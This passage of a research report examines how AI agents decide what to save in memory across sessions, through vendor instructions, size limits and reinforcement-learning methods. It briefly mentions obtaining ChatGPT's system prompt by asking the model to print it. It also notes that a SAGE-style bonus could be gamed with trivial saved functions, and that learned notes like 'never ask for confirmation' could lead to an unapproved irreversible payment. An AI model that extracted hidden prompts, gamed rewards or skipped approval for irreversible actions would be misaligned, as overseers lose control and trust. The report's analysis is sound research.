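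The harness can enforce the check itself for actions that can't be undone. Liang and colleagues proposed, but didn't test, a harness that asks the user for approval before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. Under this rule, the $1.2 million payment run would have waited for the user's approval even with Sonnet 4.6's original note in the context.

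## How much do instructions, size limits and product settings explain?

Instructions, size limits and product settings probably explain much of what agents write in their notes, but researchers have tested few of these causes separately. In the few experiments that kept the model the same, rewording the request for a note made little difference, but changing what the model could read before writing, or how it could edit old notes, made a large difference. Claims about the effects of vendors' own instructions are mostly inferred from the wording of those instructions.

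### What vendors tell their models to save

In February 2024, ChatGPT's prompt instructed the model to send the bio tool "whatever information you want to remember", with no guidance on what to leave out. Willison got this wording by asking the model to print its prompt. Such a broad instruction makes the model less likely to miss an unusual but useful fact, but it also allows the model to save trivia.

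The instructions were more selective by the time of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to DEJAN's *GPT-5 System Prompt*, an unofficial copy, the model should save information that will stay true for a long time and is likely to change later replies. When a user mentions something lasting, the model should "reason about whether it is worth saving". It should avoid saving random, short-lived or overly personal details.

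These exclusions guard against clutter, stale entries and unwelcome surprises, but they could keep out a valuable note. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy while asking for a biscuit recipe. The allergy matters for every later recipe, but it is a health detail. According to OpenAI's help page *Your year with ChatGPT*, OpenAI also trains ChatGPT not to remember such details unless the user asks. If ChatGPT doesn't save the allergy, an outsider can't tell whether the prompt or the training was responsible.

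Anthropic's API adds an instruction to the system prompt whenever a developer supplies the memory tool. In the November 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude to check its memory folder first, to "record status / progress / thoughts etc" as it works, and to assume that its context could disappear at any moment. This protects unfinished work, but it may also fill the folder with notes on the state of one task, which are useless once the task is done.

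The tool's description tells Claude to keep the folder organised. If Claude still creates clutter, developers can add a stronger request that includes the sentence "Do not create new files unless necessary." Anthropic's documentation included this sentence by November 2025.

Anthropic publishes a description of Claude Code's auto memory for users, but the wording the model receives may differ. The table compares Anthropic's April 2026 description with the narrower one from November.

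| Product and date | Instruction or guidance | Error it guards against | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2024 | Write whatever you want to remember | Missing an unexpected but useful fact | Trivial or private entries |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5, 2025 | Save lasting facts that will change replies, and avoid trivial or overly personal ones | Clutter and stale entries | Leaving out a private fact that later chats need |
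| Memory tool, November 2026 | Record progress and expect interruption | Losing unfinished work | Notes that matter only to the current task |
| Memory tool, optional request, 2025 and 2026 | Avoid needless new files | Scattered and duplicate files | Leaving out a note, or putting it where nobody will look |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Save build commands, debugging insights and architecture | Working the same things out again | Repeating what the code shows |
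| Claude Code, November 2026 | Skip what the code or CLAUDE.md already shows | Redundant notes | Leaving out facts that take a lot of work to rediscover |

Even when asked to avoid creating new files, Claude can record a fact by adding a line to an existing one. In a later session, however, it may not look for a customer's preference in a file about refunds. Claude Code's index reduces this problem for auto memory.

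Anthropic now applies a similar rule to instruction files that people write. Claude Code's /doctor command suggests cutting directory layouts, dependency lists and architecture overviews from CLAUDE.md. It keeps known pitfalls, the reasons behind decisions, and conventions that differ from a tool's defaults. This advice fits Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that much of the text in model-written files was redundant.

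### Do the exclusions work?

Real users' memories contain some details that a rule excluding personal facts might have kept out. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella found names in 1,770 memories, or 14.6% of the data, which implies about 12,100 memories in total. Locations appeared in 509 memories, including 139 that named a city and 29 that gave a postcode or address. Garimella classifies some entries as information that shouldn't be stored under OpenAI's policy.

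A name is often useful and hardly intrusive to save. Postcodes and addresses are more sensitive, but they appear in only about 0.2% of the memories, and some users may have asked ChatGPT to save them. This low rate may mean that the exclusions work fairly well for addresses, or that people rarely type their address into a chat. These counts can't separate the two explanations because they don't include facts that ChatGPT saw but didn't save.

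Donated chat histories could offer a better test. Some cover both 2024 and late 2025, so researchers could compare what ChatGPT saved under the early, open-ended instruction with what it saved under the longer one. They would also need to count how often users mentioned each kind of fact in both periods. Even then, they couldn't separate the effect of the new wording from that of the new model, because only OpenAI could run the same model with both prompts.

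### Detailed rules for notes on a simulated island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave agents much more detailed rules than the vendors' published instructions. They placed 13 agents, each running Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, on a simulated island with blocks, a rock, a ring and hills, and assigned them no goal. Every hour for 30 hours, the harness cleared each agent's context and reset the island but kept the agent's files.

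Each agent had two memory files. The episodic file recorded events. Every entry needed a one-sentence summary and a short paragraph of detail, and if the agent had nothing to add to the summary, the event didn't deserve an entry. Agents could only add to this file. They were to put lessons in the semantic file, which had stricter rules:

- Write for a future reader who has none of the present context.
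- Keep only lasting information, organised by topic.
- Mark whether a claim is verified or only suspected.
- Rewrite a belief as soon as it turns out to be wrong.
- Leave out dates and references to sessions.

The harness loaded the whole semantic file into each new session, but only the time and summary of each event. Five minutes before every reset, it also prompted the agents to update their files. The agents therefore had to decide what to write, but not when to make a final save.

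The agents wrote many specific, reusable notes. One recorded a ten-step route up the island's highest point, with coordinates and the direction to approach from. It also noted that a block thrown during a jump flies higher, and included a table of heights for different speeds. Twelve of the 13 agents recorded how to combine a jump with a move to reach the raised platforms, and the other agent never got onto one.

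The notes improved performance on some later tasks. Given an hour to put objects on the highest point, agents with notes placed 10.3 objects on average, while agents with only the blank files and their rules placed 3.5. The researchers also erased single ideas from an agent's files. Almost all the agents had learned that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra blocks. When every mention of this was erased from one agent's files, it built two towers on average instead of six, but its scores on three other tasks stayed the same.

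The rules didn't prevent false notes. One agent wrote that it should throw blocks because it couldn't stack them reliably by placing them. Erasing this belief made its towers significantly taller. Another agent recorded as fact that the rock couldn't be placed, and discovered the mistake when it happened to try again from higher up. An instruction to mark uncertain claims helps only if the model notices that it is uncertain.

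The agents rarely deleted anything, and their files grew steadily. The rules explain part of this growth, since agents couldn't delete events. But the agents had instructions to merge and rewrite the contents of the semantic file, so that file could have stayed shorter.

Because all 13 agents had the same rules for their notes, the study doesn't show what the rules contributed. Opus 4.7 might have written equally good notes after a one-line request. Five more agents ran with a shorter system prompt and without a file describing a curious personality, but this was to test whether they would still invent activities. The erasures show that the content of the notes mattered, but not whether the instructions improved it.

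### Experiments that changed the instructions

Liu's text games come closer to testing whether the wording of the request for a note matters. Rewording it hardly helped, but letting the writer read the full record of earlier attempts helped a lot. Poor notes in these games therefore had more to do with missing information than with bad wording.

The rules for editing old notes also had a large effect. In the puzzle experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 did much worse when it could rewrite its lessons than when it could only add and delete them. In products, an instruction to keep notes "coherent and organized" encourages rewriting. A tidy folder is easier to search, but each rewrite risks dropping a condition or an exception.

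Existing content in the memory file can also act like an instruction. Liang and colleagues put a hobby profile there, which led Sonnet 4.6 to write fewer standing rules but had no consistent effect on the other Claude models. An example that improves one model's notes may therefore have no effect on another's.

In all of these experiments, agents were asked to write a note or given a step for writing one. In a few runs in *Delivery, Not Storage*, agents could choose whether to write notes. Those runs suggest that loading existing notes can do more to make an agent maintain its memory than encouraging it to do so in an instruction file.

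Many benchmarks don't let agents choose what to save. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) puts an instruction such as "Please memorize the following information" before every piece of text. The paper acknowledges that changes to the prompt can shift the results, so it uses the same template for every agent. This makes the comparison between memory systems fairer, but the results can't show what an agent would save without being told to.

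The survey by Ding and colleagues suggests that this gap is common. Of the 435 works it covers, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 68 deal with the earlier stage of deciding which observations to keep.

A direct test would run the same model through the same sessions with different instructions about saving notes, then measure how much the notes help later rather than just count them. Suppose "save what may be useful" produces 40 notes, of which 12 are useful, while "avoid needless notes" produces 10, of which 8 are useful. The second instruction produces a higher share of useful notes (80% versus 30%), but the first produces four more useful notes. If every session loads all the notes and each is 20 tokens long, the first instruction's 30 extra notes add 600 tokens per session. The first instruction is then better if its four extra useful notes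 save more than 150 tokens each in an average session.

### Size limits and loading rules

A product can limit what the model stores, how much it writes at once, or how much of the stored text it sees later. These limits cause different errors. A full store prevents the model from saving new facts, while a loading limit lets it save a note that it may never see in later sessions.

| Where the limit applies | Limit | What happens beyond it |
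|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's saved memories in 2025 | A fixed capacity | ChatGPT couldn't add entries until the user deleted some |
| Text file viewed with the memory tool | 16,000 characters | Claude sees a shortened version and has to request the rest |
| Claude Code's auto memory index | 200 lines or 25 KB | Claude Code saves the text but doesn't load it at the start |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, with a 200,000-token context window | 40,000 characters | Claude gets the start of the file and a message to read the rest |

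The memory tool leaves the maximum file size to the developer. According to the tool description Claude receives, the "create" command can replace an existing file, but Anthropic's recommended implementation returns an error instead. This mismatch could cause refused writes like those that left Gemini 4 Argon with gaps in its notebook. A developer can avoid the error by allowing replacement, but this makes it easier for Claude to lose old notes.

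Tight size limits can encourage a model to write short, well-chosen notes, but also to merge entries that should have stayed separate. Claude Code's reminder about a nearly full index suggests both merging entries and moving details into other files. Moving details preserves the conditions under which each lesson applies, while merging may turn two specific lessons into one overly broad rule. This is an inference from Claude Code's design and from the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which did not test Claude Code with different limits.

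In Liu's games, the designer's much more useful notes fit within the size limit, so the limit wasn't the main problem. A larger limit might still have helped, because a writer that doesn't yet understand the rules could pass on more of what it saw.

Other settings can make the model appear to have written too little or ignored its notes. Claude Code turns auto memory off by default for most sessions in self-hosted environments, so an empty memory folder there may not be a result of Claude's judgement. Claude Code can also hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate instance with its own context. The subagent usually doesn't load the main session's auto memory, so it may repeat a mistake already recorded there.

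### Saving during the task or afterwards

A model that saves during a task has the details in its context but must predict which will matter later. A background process, such as Anthropic's dreaming, can compare many sessions and correct an entry after the situation changes. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* gives OpenAI's example of a trip to Singapore planned for July, which ChatGPT's background process rewrites as a past trip once the month is over. The older bio tool would have made that change only if a later chat prompted it.

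OpenAI's published score for how well ChatGPT follows users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Both versions used a background process, so the increase can't show whether background saving helps. Factual recall had risen earlier, when OpenAI added the first background process, but that update also gave the model more information from old chats. OpenAI therefore changed how much text was stored as well as when it was written.

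*Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses a second model to keep notes during the task. This memory agent records facts about the user, tool results and unfinished goals, and decides when to remind the agent doing the work. In a variant without the stored notes, the second model's advice still helped on some tasks, especially in telecoms, but made results on airline tasks worse than with no second model. Mem0, a general memory system, also raised the average score.

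The comparison suggests that stored notes make a helper's advice more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the second model writes better notes than the working agent would have. A separate model can save notes without interrupting the main task, but it adds running costs.

### The cost of notes and who pays

The form of a note can affect how much a task costs much more than how likely it is to succeed. *REM* (2026) tested several kinds of memory on 99 coding tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout. The "oracle" conditions show a best case for choosing which memory to load, not the result of an ordinary search. A trajectory is a record of an earlier run.

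| Memory | Tasks solved, out of 99 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23, 26 and 25 in three runs | 452,000 |
| Wrong summary | 23 | 431,000 |
| Oracle summary | 23 | 378,000 |
| Oracle trajectory | 24 | 768,000 |
| REM | 27, 29 and 26 in three runs | 374,000 |

With the trajectory, the agent used about twice as many tokens as with the summary and solved one more task, a difference that could easily be chance. With REM, the agent solved about 2.7 more tasks per run than with no memory and used 17% fewer tokens. It reads a retrieved document at the start. If a test fails, it also sees a record of earlier edits and checks, limited to 12,000 characters, for one turn. REM changes the content, length and timing of the memory together, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped. Even with the wrong summary, the agent used 5% fewer tokens than with no memory, so small savings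 may have nothing to do with the note's content.

Developers who use the memory tool through Anthropic's API pay for the tokens that notes consume. ChatGPT's users don't pay separately for each memory, so OpenAI bears that cost. The developers and OpenAI therefore both have a reason to keep notes short, but ChatGPT users who benefit from a long memory don't see what it costs. Costs probably affect notes through the limits and instructions that a company chooses, since none of the vendors' instructions on saving mentions a bill. This report includes no experiments that vary who pays.

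Showing users each save may affect how notes are corrected more than how they are written. The notices in ChatGPT and Claude Code let users remove a bad entry before a later session uses it. The GPT-5 prompt that DEJAN published requires the model to call the bio tool before it tells a user that it will remember something. This prevents the model from promising to remember something it hasn't saved, but it could also lead the model to save something trivial just to reply with a polite "noted".

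Background saving has no such moment in the chat. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported the list of sources under a reply as a new control in May. This list can alert a user to a wrong memory, but only after ChatGPT has used it.

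## Does training on single tasks teach agents to neglect later sessions?

Training on single tasks could teach agents to neglect later sessions, because they earn no reward for notes that help only after the task has ended. The simplest version of this hypothesis predicts that agents write few notes, which fits poorly with models that write many without being asked. A weaker version predicts notes that serve a later reader badly, which fits better, but such notes could have other causes. Models do better on later tasks when their training rewards later use of what they wrote, although most of these experiments also changed other things.

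### How reward reaches a note

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training raises the probability of the actions that came before a high reward. In a widely used method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and some versions divide this difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Training makes every action in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

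Suppose an agent passes two of four attempts at a task, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The advantage is +0.5 for each passing attempt and −0.5 for each failing one. If the agent also wrote a note in one of the passing attempts, training makes that note more likely, even if it didn't help the agent pass. Over many tasks these coincidences cancel out, leaving the average effect of writing notes on reward. Credit assignment gets harder the further the reward is from the action.

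### A model with two sessions

Suppose an agent can write a note in session one that it may need in session two. Four quantities determine whether training favours the note:

- c is the reward that session one loses because the agent spent tokens or time on the note
- p is the chance that session two needs the note
- Δ is how much the note raises the chance of success when session two needs it
- γ is the weight that training gives to session two's reward when it scores actions in session one

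Let s be the expected reward in session one without the note, and q the expected reward in session two without it. If training counts only session one, writing the note earns s − c and not writing it earns s, so the advantage of writing is −c.

If training counts both sessions, the agent earns s − c + γ(q + pΔ) when it writes a note and s + γq when it doesn't. The advantage of writing the note is therefore γpΔ − c.

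With c = 0.01, γ = 1, p = 0.3 and Δ = 0.5, the advantage of writing the note is −0.01 when only session one counts and 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.01 = +0.14 when both sessions count. When both count, the note is worth writing if more than 2% of later sessions need it.

The size of c matters a lot. If the grader checks only whether the task succeeded, and writing the note doesn't use time or context that the task needs, c is zero. Training on single sessions then neither encourages nor discourages notes, so a model that already wrote them might continue to.

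The same reasoning applies to the choice between two notes. Suppose a precise note has a Δ of 0.5 and a vague one of the same length has a Δ of 0.1. Both earn the same reward if only session one counts, but if both sessions count, the precise note earns 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.12 more. Training on single sessions can therefore fail to reward good notes even when it doesn't change how many notes the model writes.

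A model may be slow to learn to leave the note even when its reward counts the second session. Suppose each session succeeds about half the time, and the model writes the note in four of eight attempts. The difference in average reward between attempts with and without the note has a standard error of about 0.5, more than three times the note's true benefit of 0.14. Training would need about 50 groups of eight attempts before the benefit reached twice the standard error.

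### Why training on single tasks can still produce notes

A note can earn reward within a single task if the task is long enough to need compaction. *QUEST* (2026), a method for training research agents, divides each long attempt at every compaction and gives all the parts the same final reward. A summary written in the first part can then earn reward by helping the third. (Papers on such training often call these parts "sessions". They are called segments here, because the task continues from one to the next.)

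A reader in the next segment of a long task is still working on the same request, so it can use a note like "the second approach failed" without a date, a source or the name of the project. A reader in a new session needs those details. Training on long tasks could therefore teach a model to write notes that are useful within the task but not in later sessions.

In *Mosaic*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the reward structure matters within a task. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, in different ways on 1,000 search tasks, then tested it with compaction on BrowseComp, the benchmark of difficult web searches.

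| Training | Questions answered correctly | Segments per question |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.80% | 1.70 |
| GRPO with one segment per task | 34.68% | 1.24 |
| Several segments sharing one reward | 35.31% | 3.17 |
| Several segments, with Mosaic's reward | 38.86% | 2.35 |

Training on one segment produced most of the improvement. Sharing the reward across segments added 0.63 percentage points, less than each score's standard error of about 1.3 points on 1,266 questions. Practice with compaction apparently made little difference by itself. However, the model trained on one segment needed a second segment for at most about a quarter of the questions, so most of the test did not depend on its summaries.

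Mosaic adds a separate reward for each segment except the last, based on how much the segment raises the model's likelihood of giving the correct answer. A summary that drops a key fact lowers that likelihood and loses reward. The share of segments that raised the likelihood was 37% before training, 48% with a shared reward and 60% with Mosaic. Mosaic also used fewer segments than the shared reward did, so the segments themselves became more useful.

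A grader can also reward notes directly. If the person or model scoring a coding task gives higher scores to repositories with a full changelog, writing one raises the reward in session one and c becomes negative. Because the grader already has the context of the task, it may give a high score to a summary that omits what a newcomer needs. Cognition could only guess how Anthropic's training led Sonnet 4.5 to write summaries unprompted. A grader of this kind is one possible explanation.

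Models also learn from demonstrations. If a developer first trains a model to imitate agents that keep logs, the model may write logs before reinforcement learning begins. Product instructions can also prompt a model to write notes that its training never rewarded. For example, the instructions for Anthropic's memory tool tell Claude to record its progress.

### Few notes, or notes for the wrong reader?

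The simplest form of the hypothesis requires c to be positive and large enough to affect training. Agents should then write little unless asked. In the few runs reported in *Delivery, Not Storage*, agents made at most one voluntary write each, which fits this prediction. But Sonnet 4.5 in Devin sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the task itself, which is hard to explain if training had steadily penalised it for writing notes.

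The weaker form assumes only that reward doesn't depend on whether a note helps later. Agents may still write many notes, but this form predicts that the notes will repeat what the agent can already see in the next session, omit what it can't, or leave out the conditions under which a lesson applies. Devin's summaries had the first two faults, and many of the permission notes that Liang and colleagues collected had the third.

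These faults could have causes other than training. In Liu's text games, writers left out useful observations largely because they had seen too little in one attempt to know what mattered. Even an agent trained extensively on multi-session work would face that problem. Vague notes may also come from a model's limited ability, which makes its answers vague too.

Unlike these other explanations, the weaker form predicts that a model's notes would become more useful when a researcher rewards their later use without changing the model's ability or information, even if the model doesn't write more of them.

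### Paying for reuse in the next task

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that closely resembles the two-session model. The agent, based on the open model Qwen2.5-32B, worked in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. AppWorld's tasks come in groups of three with similar instructions but different simulated users.

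The agent could save short programs, which the paper calls skills, and reuse them in later tasks. In one example, it writes a function that finds a user's Spotify password and logs in, which it can call in the next task instead of repeating the steps. A saved function is a note in the sense used here, although the harness can run it without the model having to interpret it.

The training method, SAGE, gives the agent two tasks from the same group in order. If r₁ and r₂ are the ordinary scores for the tasks, the rewards are:

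- R₁ = r₁, plus 1 if both tasks succeed and the second uses a function saved in the first
- R₂ = r₂, plus 1 if the second task succeeds using such a function

The researchers compared SAGE with GRPO on single tasks, where the agent had no library of functions. They also tested the SAGE-trained model with an empty library.

| Training and memory | Groups with all three tasks completed | Individual tasks completed | Tokens generated per task |
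|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single tasks, no library | 51.8% | 69.2% | 3,613 |
| SAGE, empty library | 54.8% | 71.4% | 1,937 |
| SAGE, own library | 60.7% | 72.0% | 1,475 |

The saved functions account for 5.9 of the 8.9 points by which SAGE beat single-task training on complete groups. They had almost no effect on the share of individual tasks completed, but they reduced the work involved. The other 3 points could come from any of several differences, such as the SAGE model first imitating 1,129 successful examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues report that SAGE also did significantly better than single-task GRPO that started from the same imitation training.

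After SAGE training, the model saved fewer functions than it had before any training, but it used more of them and succeeded more often when it did, so the improvement didn't come from saving more. Before training, having the library lowered the share of individual tasks completed from 34.7% to 30.7%. Under the weaker hypothesis, we would expect this from a model that is told to save things but has never been rewarded for saving useful ones. But the untrained model was also worse at the tasks themselves, so its functions may have been poor for that reason.

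The agent gets a bonus for any use of a saved function when both tasks succeed, even if the function didn't help. It could therefore save a trivial function and call it in the next task just to collect the bonus. Still, the bonus seems to have been useful, because with an alternative reward based on outcomes, the agent completed only 55.4% of the groups.

Training on a longer chain of tasks didn't help either. When Wang and colleagues trained the agent on three tasks in a row, it completed 54.8% of groups, compared with 60.7% for the shorter chain. They suggest that most of the reward for writing went to the first task, and that attempts became harder to compare because their libraries had diverged more by the start of each later task.

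The training pairs were also much more alike than most people's sessions. Some tasks in a group have identical wording and differ only in the user. This puts p close to 1 and leaves little chance for an over-broad lesson to do harm. The same scheme applied to permission notes could reward "never ask for confirmation" if every later task in training were another harmless clean-up. To teach a model to keep the conditions on a lesson, training would need some later tasks where the lesson looks relevant but is wrong.

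### Giving up some success now for more later

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a discount like γ directly. Its method, LaMer, gives a small open model up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the harness prompts the model to write a reflection, which the model can read during the next attempt. Actions earn reward from the current attempt and from later ones, weighted 0.6 for the next attempt and 0.36 for the one after. Training scores each reflection by the reward of the next attempt.

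The table compares LaMer with the strongest of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods, trained on the same number of attempts. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop is a simulated online shop.

| Task | Ordinary training: first attempt | Ordinary training: within three attempts | LaMer: first attempt | LaMer: within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
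| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer made the first attempt worse and the later ones much better. Ordinary training would discourage this because it rewards each attempt only for its own result. Product developers have to decide how much worse a first attempt users would accept in exchange for better later ones. Someone who asks an agent to fix one bug may not want it to use the session to learn about the repository.

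Better notes may explain the gain, but the model may also have explored more in the first attempt and so had more to write about. Still, the reflections did carry useful information. On MineSweeper, agents that remembered only their reflections succeeded 80.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for agents that remembered only the full record of earlier attempts and 74.4% for agents that remembered both. In the puzzle experiment by Zhang and colleagues, raw records did better than written lessons, but that model hadn't been trained on how much its lessons helped later.

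LaMer requires a reflection after every failure, so it can't show whether training makes a model write more often. Each new attempt also starts from the same position as the last, so the model never has to judge whether a lesson applies to a different task.

*MAGE* (2026) rewards improvement from one attempt to the next. If two attempts score R₁ and R₂, actions in the first earn R₁ + γ(R₂ − R₁), or (1 − γ)R₁ + γR₂, ignoring any discount within an attempt. At γ = 0.6, the second attempt counts for more than the first, and at γ = 1, only the second counts. A developer who wanted good notes without worse work in the current session would need a low γ or a separate reward for the current task.

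### Training a model to manage memory

Some researchers train a separate model to decide what to store. Du calls this learned control, in contrast to fixed rules and to prompted control, where a model decides using its general ability, without training for the task. In *Memory-R1* (2025), a memory manager reads each new turn of a conversation and chooses to add, update or delete an entry, or to do nothing. A second model then uses the memory to answer a question, and the manager receives a reward if the answer is correct. The second model stays the same while the manager trains, so the manager can increase its reward only by leaving better memories.

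*Mem-α* (2025) also scores a memory by the answers to later questions, asked after the agent has read a whole series of conversations. *Learning to Remember* (2026) gives each session that writes to memory the average score of the later sessions that answer questions. Averaging has the same effect as p in the two-session model. If one of ten later questions needs a fact, and recording it raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.5, the writing session gains 0.05.

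*Learning to Remember* adds a smaller reward for the share of tool calls that are valid. Such a reward could discourage the rejected writes that left gaps in Gemini 4 Argon's notebook, but it would not improve the content of the notes that were accepted.

A single score for a long series of writes gives the memory manager little information about which ones helped. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) therefore trains another model to score each step. That model learns from rules that credit a new entry only if it adds evidence missing from the memory, so a duplicate gets no credit even when the final answer is right.

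*UNI-MEM* (Xia, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) traces the reward back further. Its manager, a 4-billion-parameter model, reads a conversation in passages of up to two messages and can search, create, update and delete memory entries. The training data identify which messages contain the evidence for each later question. If a question's evidence was in the fifth passage, the researchers give an answering model the surviving entries from that passage. A correct answer earns reward for the step that handled the passage and for any later step that changed or deleted entries from it.

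This test skips the manager's own search, so a failed search can't lower a good note's score. The manager learns to search in separate training rounds.

The table shows results on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. All the managers used the same tools and harness.

| Memory manager | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 76.58% |
| Qwen3-4B after imitating GPT-5.4 | 83.56% |
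| The same, then standard GRPO | 84.02% |
| The same, then UNI-MEM's reinforcement learning | 88.80% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 87.05% |

The best earlier system that used reinforcement learning scored 77.87%, almost 11 points below UNI-MEM. Much of that lead comes from the harness and the imitation training. Training the model to imitate a stronger model's notes added 6.98 points, while reinforcement learning that rewarded later use of the notes added 5.24. A larger model came close to UNI-MEM's score without either kind of training.

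Standard GRPO added only 0.46 points, although it also rewarded correct answers to later questions. It gave the same credit to each of the hundreds of steps in a series. So rewarding success in later sessions may help little unless training can also identify which notes mattered.

Xia and colleagues tested writing and searching separately by having a trained and an untrained manager search each other's memories. The untrained manager's score rose from 76.58% to 84.76% when it searched the trained manager's entries. The trained manager scored 81.08% when it searched the untrained manager's entries, so most of the improvement came from the stored text. The trained manager's entries also helped an answering model that had not been used in training.

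The paper doesn't count entries, so it doesn't show whether training made the manager write more. Its examples do show changes in what it wrote. In one, the trained and untrained managers both wrongly recorded that a woman named Jolene was married. After she corrected this, the trained manager changed the old entry, while the untrained one added a new entry and left the wrong one in place.

UNI-MEM gives the manager little reason to write less. The prompt instructs it to capture every stated fact, including minor ones. Steps that no later question depends on don't affect training, and the reward doesn't penalize the number or length of entries. By the first section's yardstick, the training rewards p·b and ignores r and w. It can correct missing and stale notes, but it can't teach a manager that a trivial note isn't worth loading into every session.

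Reward from later sessions may also change behaviour more than notes, since in SMB Bench it mainly made a model's decisions steadier.

### What developers disclose

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a developer's report on a model for scientific and agentic work, describes a reward that covers only a single task. A verifier scores the complete attempt, and every step in that attempt shares the outcome reward. A separate weight determines whether an intermediate behaviour receives positive credit. Under the two-session model, a note that is useful only in a later task would add nothing to the outcome reward.

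The report also describes training tasks that reduce each repository's history to a single commit so that the agent can't look up the real fix. This is a sensible way to prevent cheating, but it could affect how agents treat handovers. The agent never learns from these tasks to find an earlier session's work in the commits, which Anthropic's harness for long projects relies on it to do. Other training or a clear instruction could make up for this.

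OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save health details unasked, and Anthropic says its latest models are more discerning about what to remember. Neither statement shows whether the company rewards a note for its effect in a later session. Several kinds of training could have produced the result Anthropic describes, including imitation and training that improves general ability.

An outsider would need to know three things to apply the hypothesis to a particular commercial model: what share of its training tasks continue into another session, whether the earlier session gets credit for the later result, and whether length reduces the reward. These can't be inferred from behaviour alone, since a model might write many summaries because its grader rewarded them, because its demonstrations contained them, or because they helped after compaction in long training tasks.

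### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would train two copies of the same model with the same tools, demonstrations and tasks. Tasks would come in pairs, one per session, with the context cleared between sessions and a memory folder that persists. Both copies would complete both sessions. In one copy, actions in session one would be credited only with that session's reward, while in the other they would also be credited with session two's reward, weighted by γ. Both copies would get the same practice at reading and writing notes, and only the credit for writing them would differ.

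SAGE doesn't show whether training on single tasks teaches agents to neglect later sessions, because its main comparison was with an agent that had no library and so couldn't save anything. Mosaic holds the model and the benchmark constant, but all its segments belong to one task. UNI-MEM has real later questions, but its manager is prompted to write down everything.

After training, both copies would work through new pairs without any request to take notes. The researchers would know in advance what each second session needs:

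- In some pairs, session two needs a fact that took work to discover, such as the build flag in the first section.
- In others, session one offers plenty to record but session two needs none of it.
- In the rest, session two looks similar to session one, but the earlier lesson would cause a mistake.

Counting notes would test the simple form of the hypothesis, which predicts that the copy rewarded for one session records fewer of the needed facts. If one copy recorded 60% of them and the other 75%, the researchers would need about 150 pairs per copy to detect the difference reliably. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because two runs with identical rewards can produce different habits. Wang and colleagues averaged three evaluations of each trained model, which doesn't measure the variation between training runs.

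To test the weaker form, the researchers could give both copies' notes to the same third model and compare how often it succeeds in session two. The third model took part in neither training run, so it couldn't have learned to favour either copy's style. If both copies wrote notes equally often, but notes from the copy rewarded for both sessions helped the third model more, the reward would have changed what the copy wrote rather than how often.

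The copy trained on one session might keep all the note-writing habits it learned from demonstrations if it has a generous token budget, but lose them if training penalizes every extra token. Running the experiment under both conditions would show whether single-task training stops the agent from writing notes by itself or only when it also rewards brevity.
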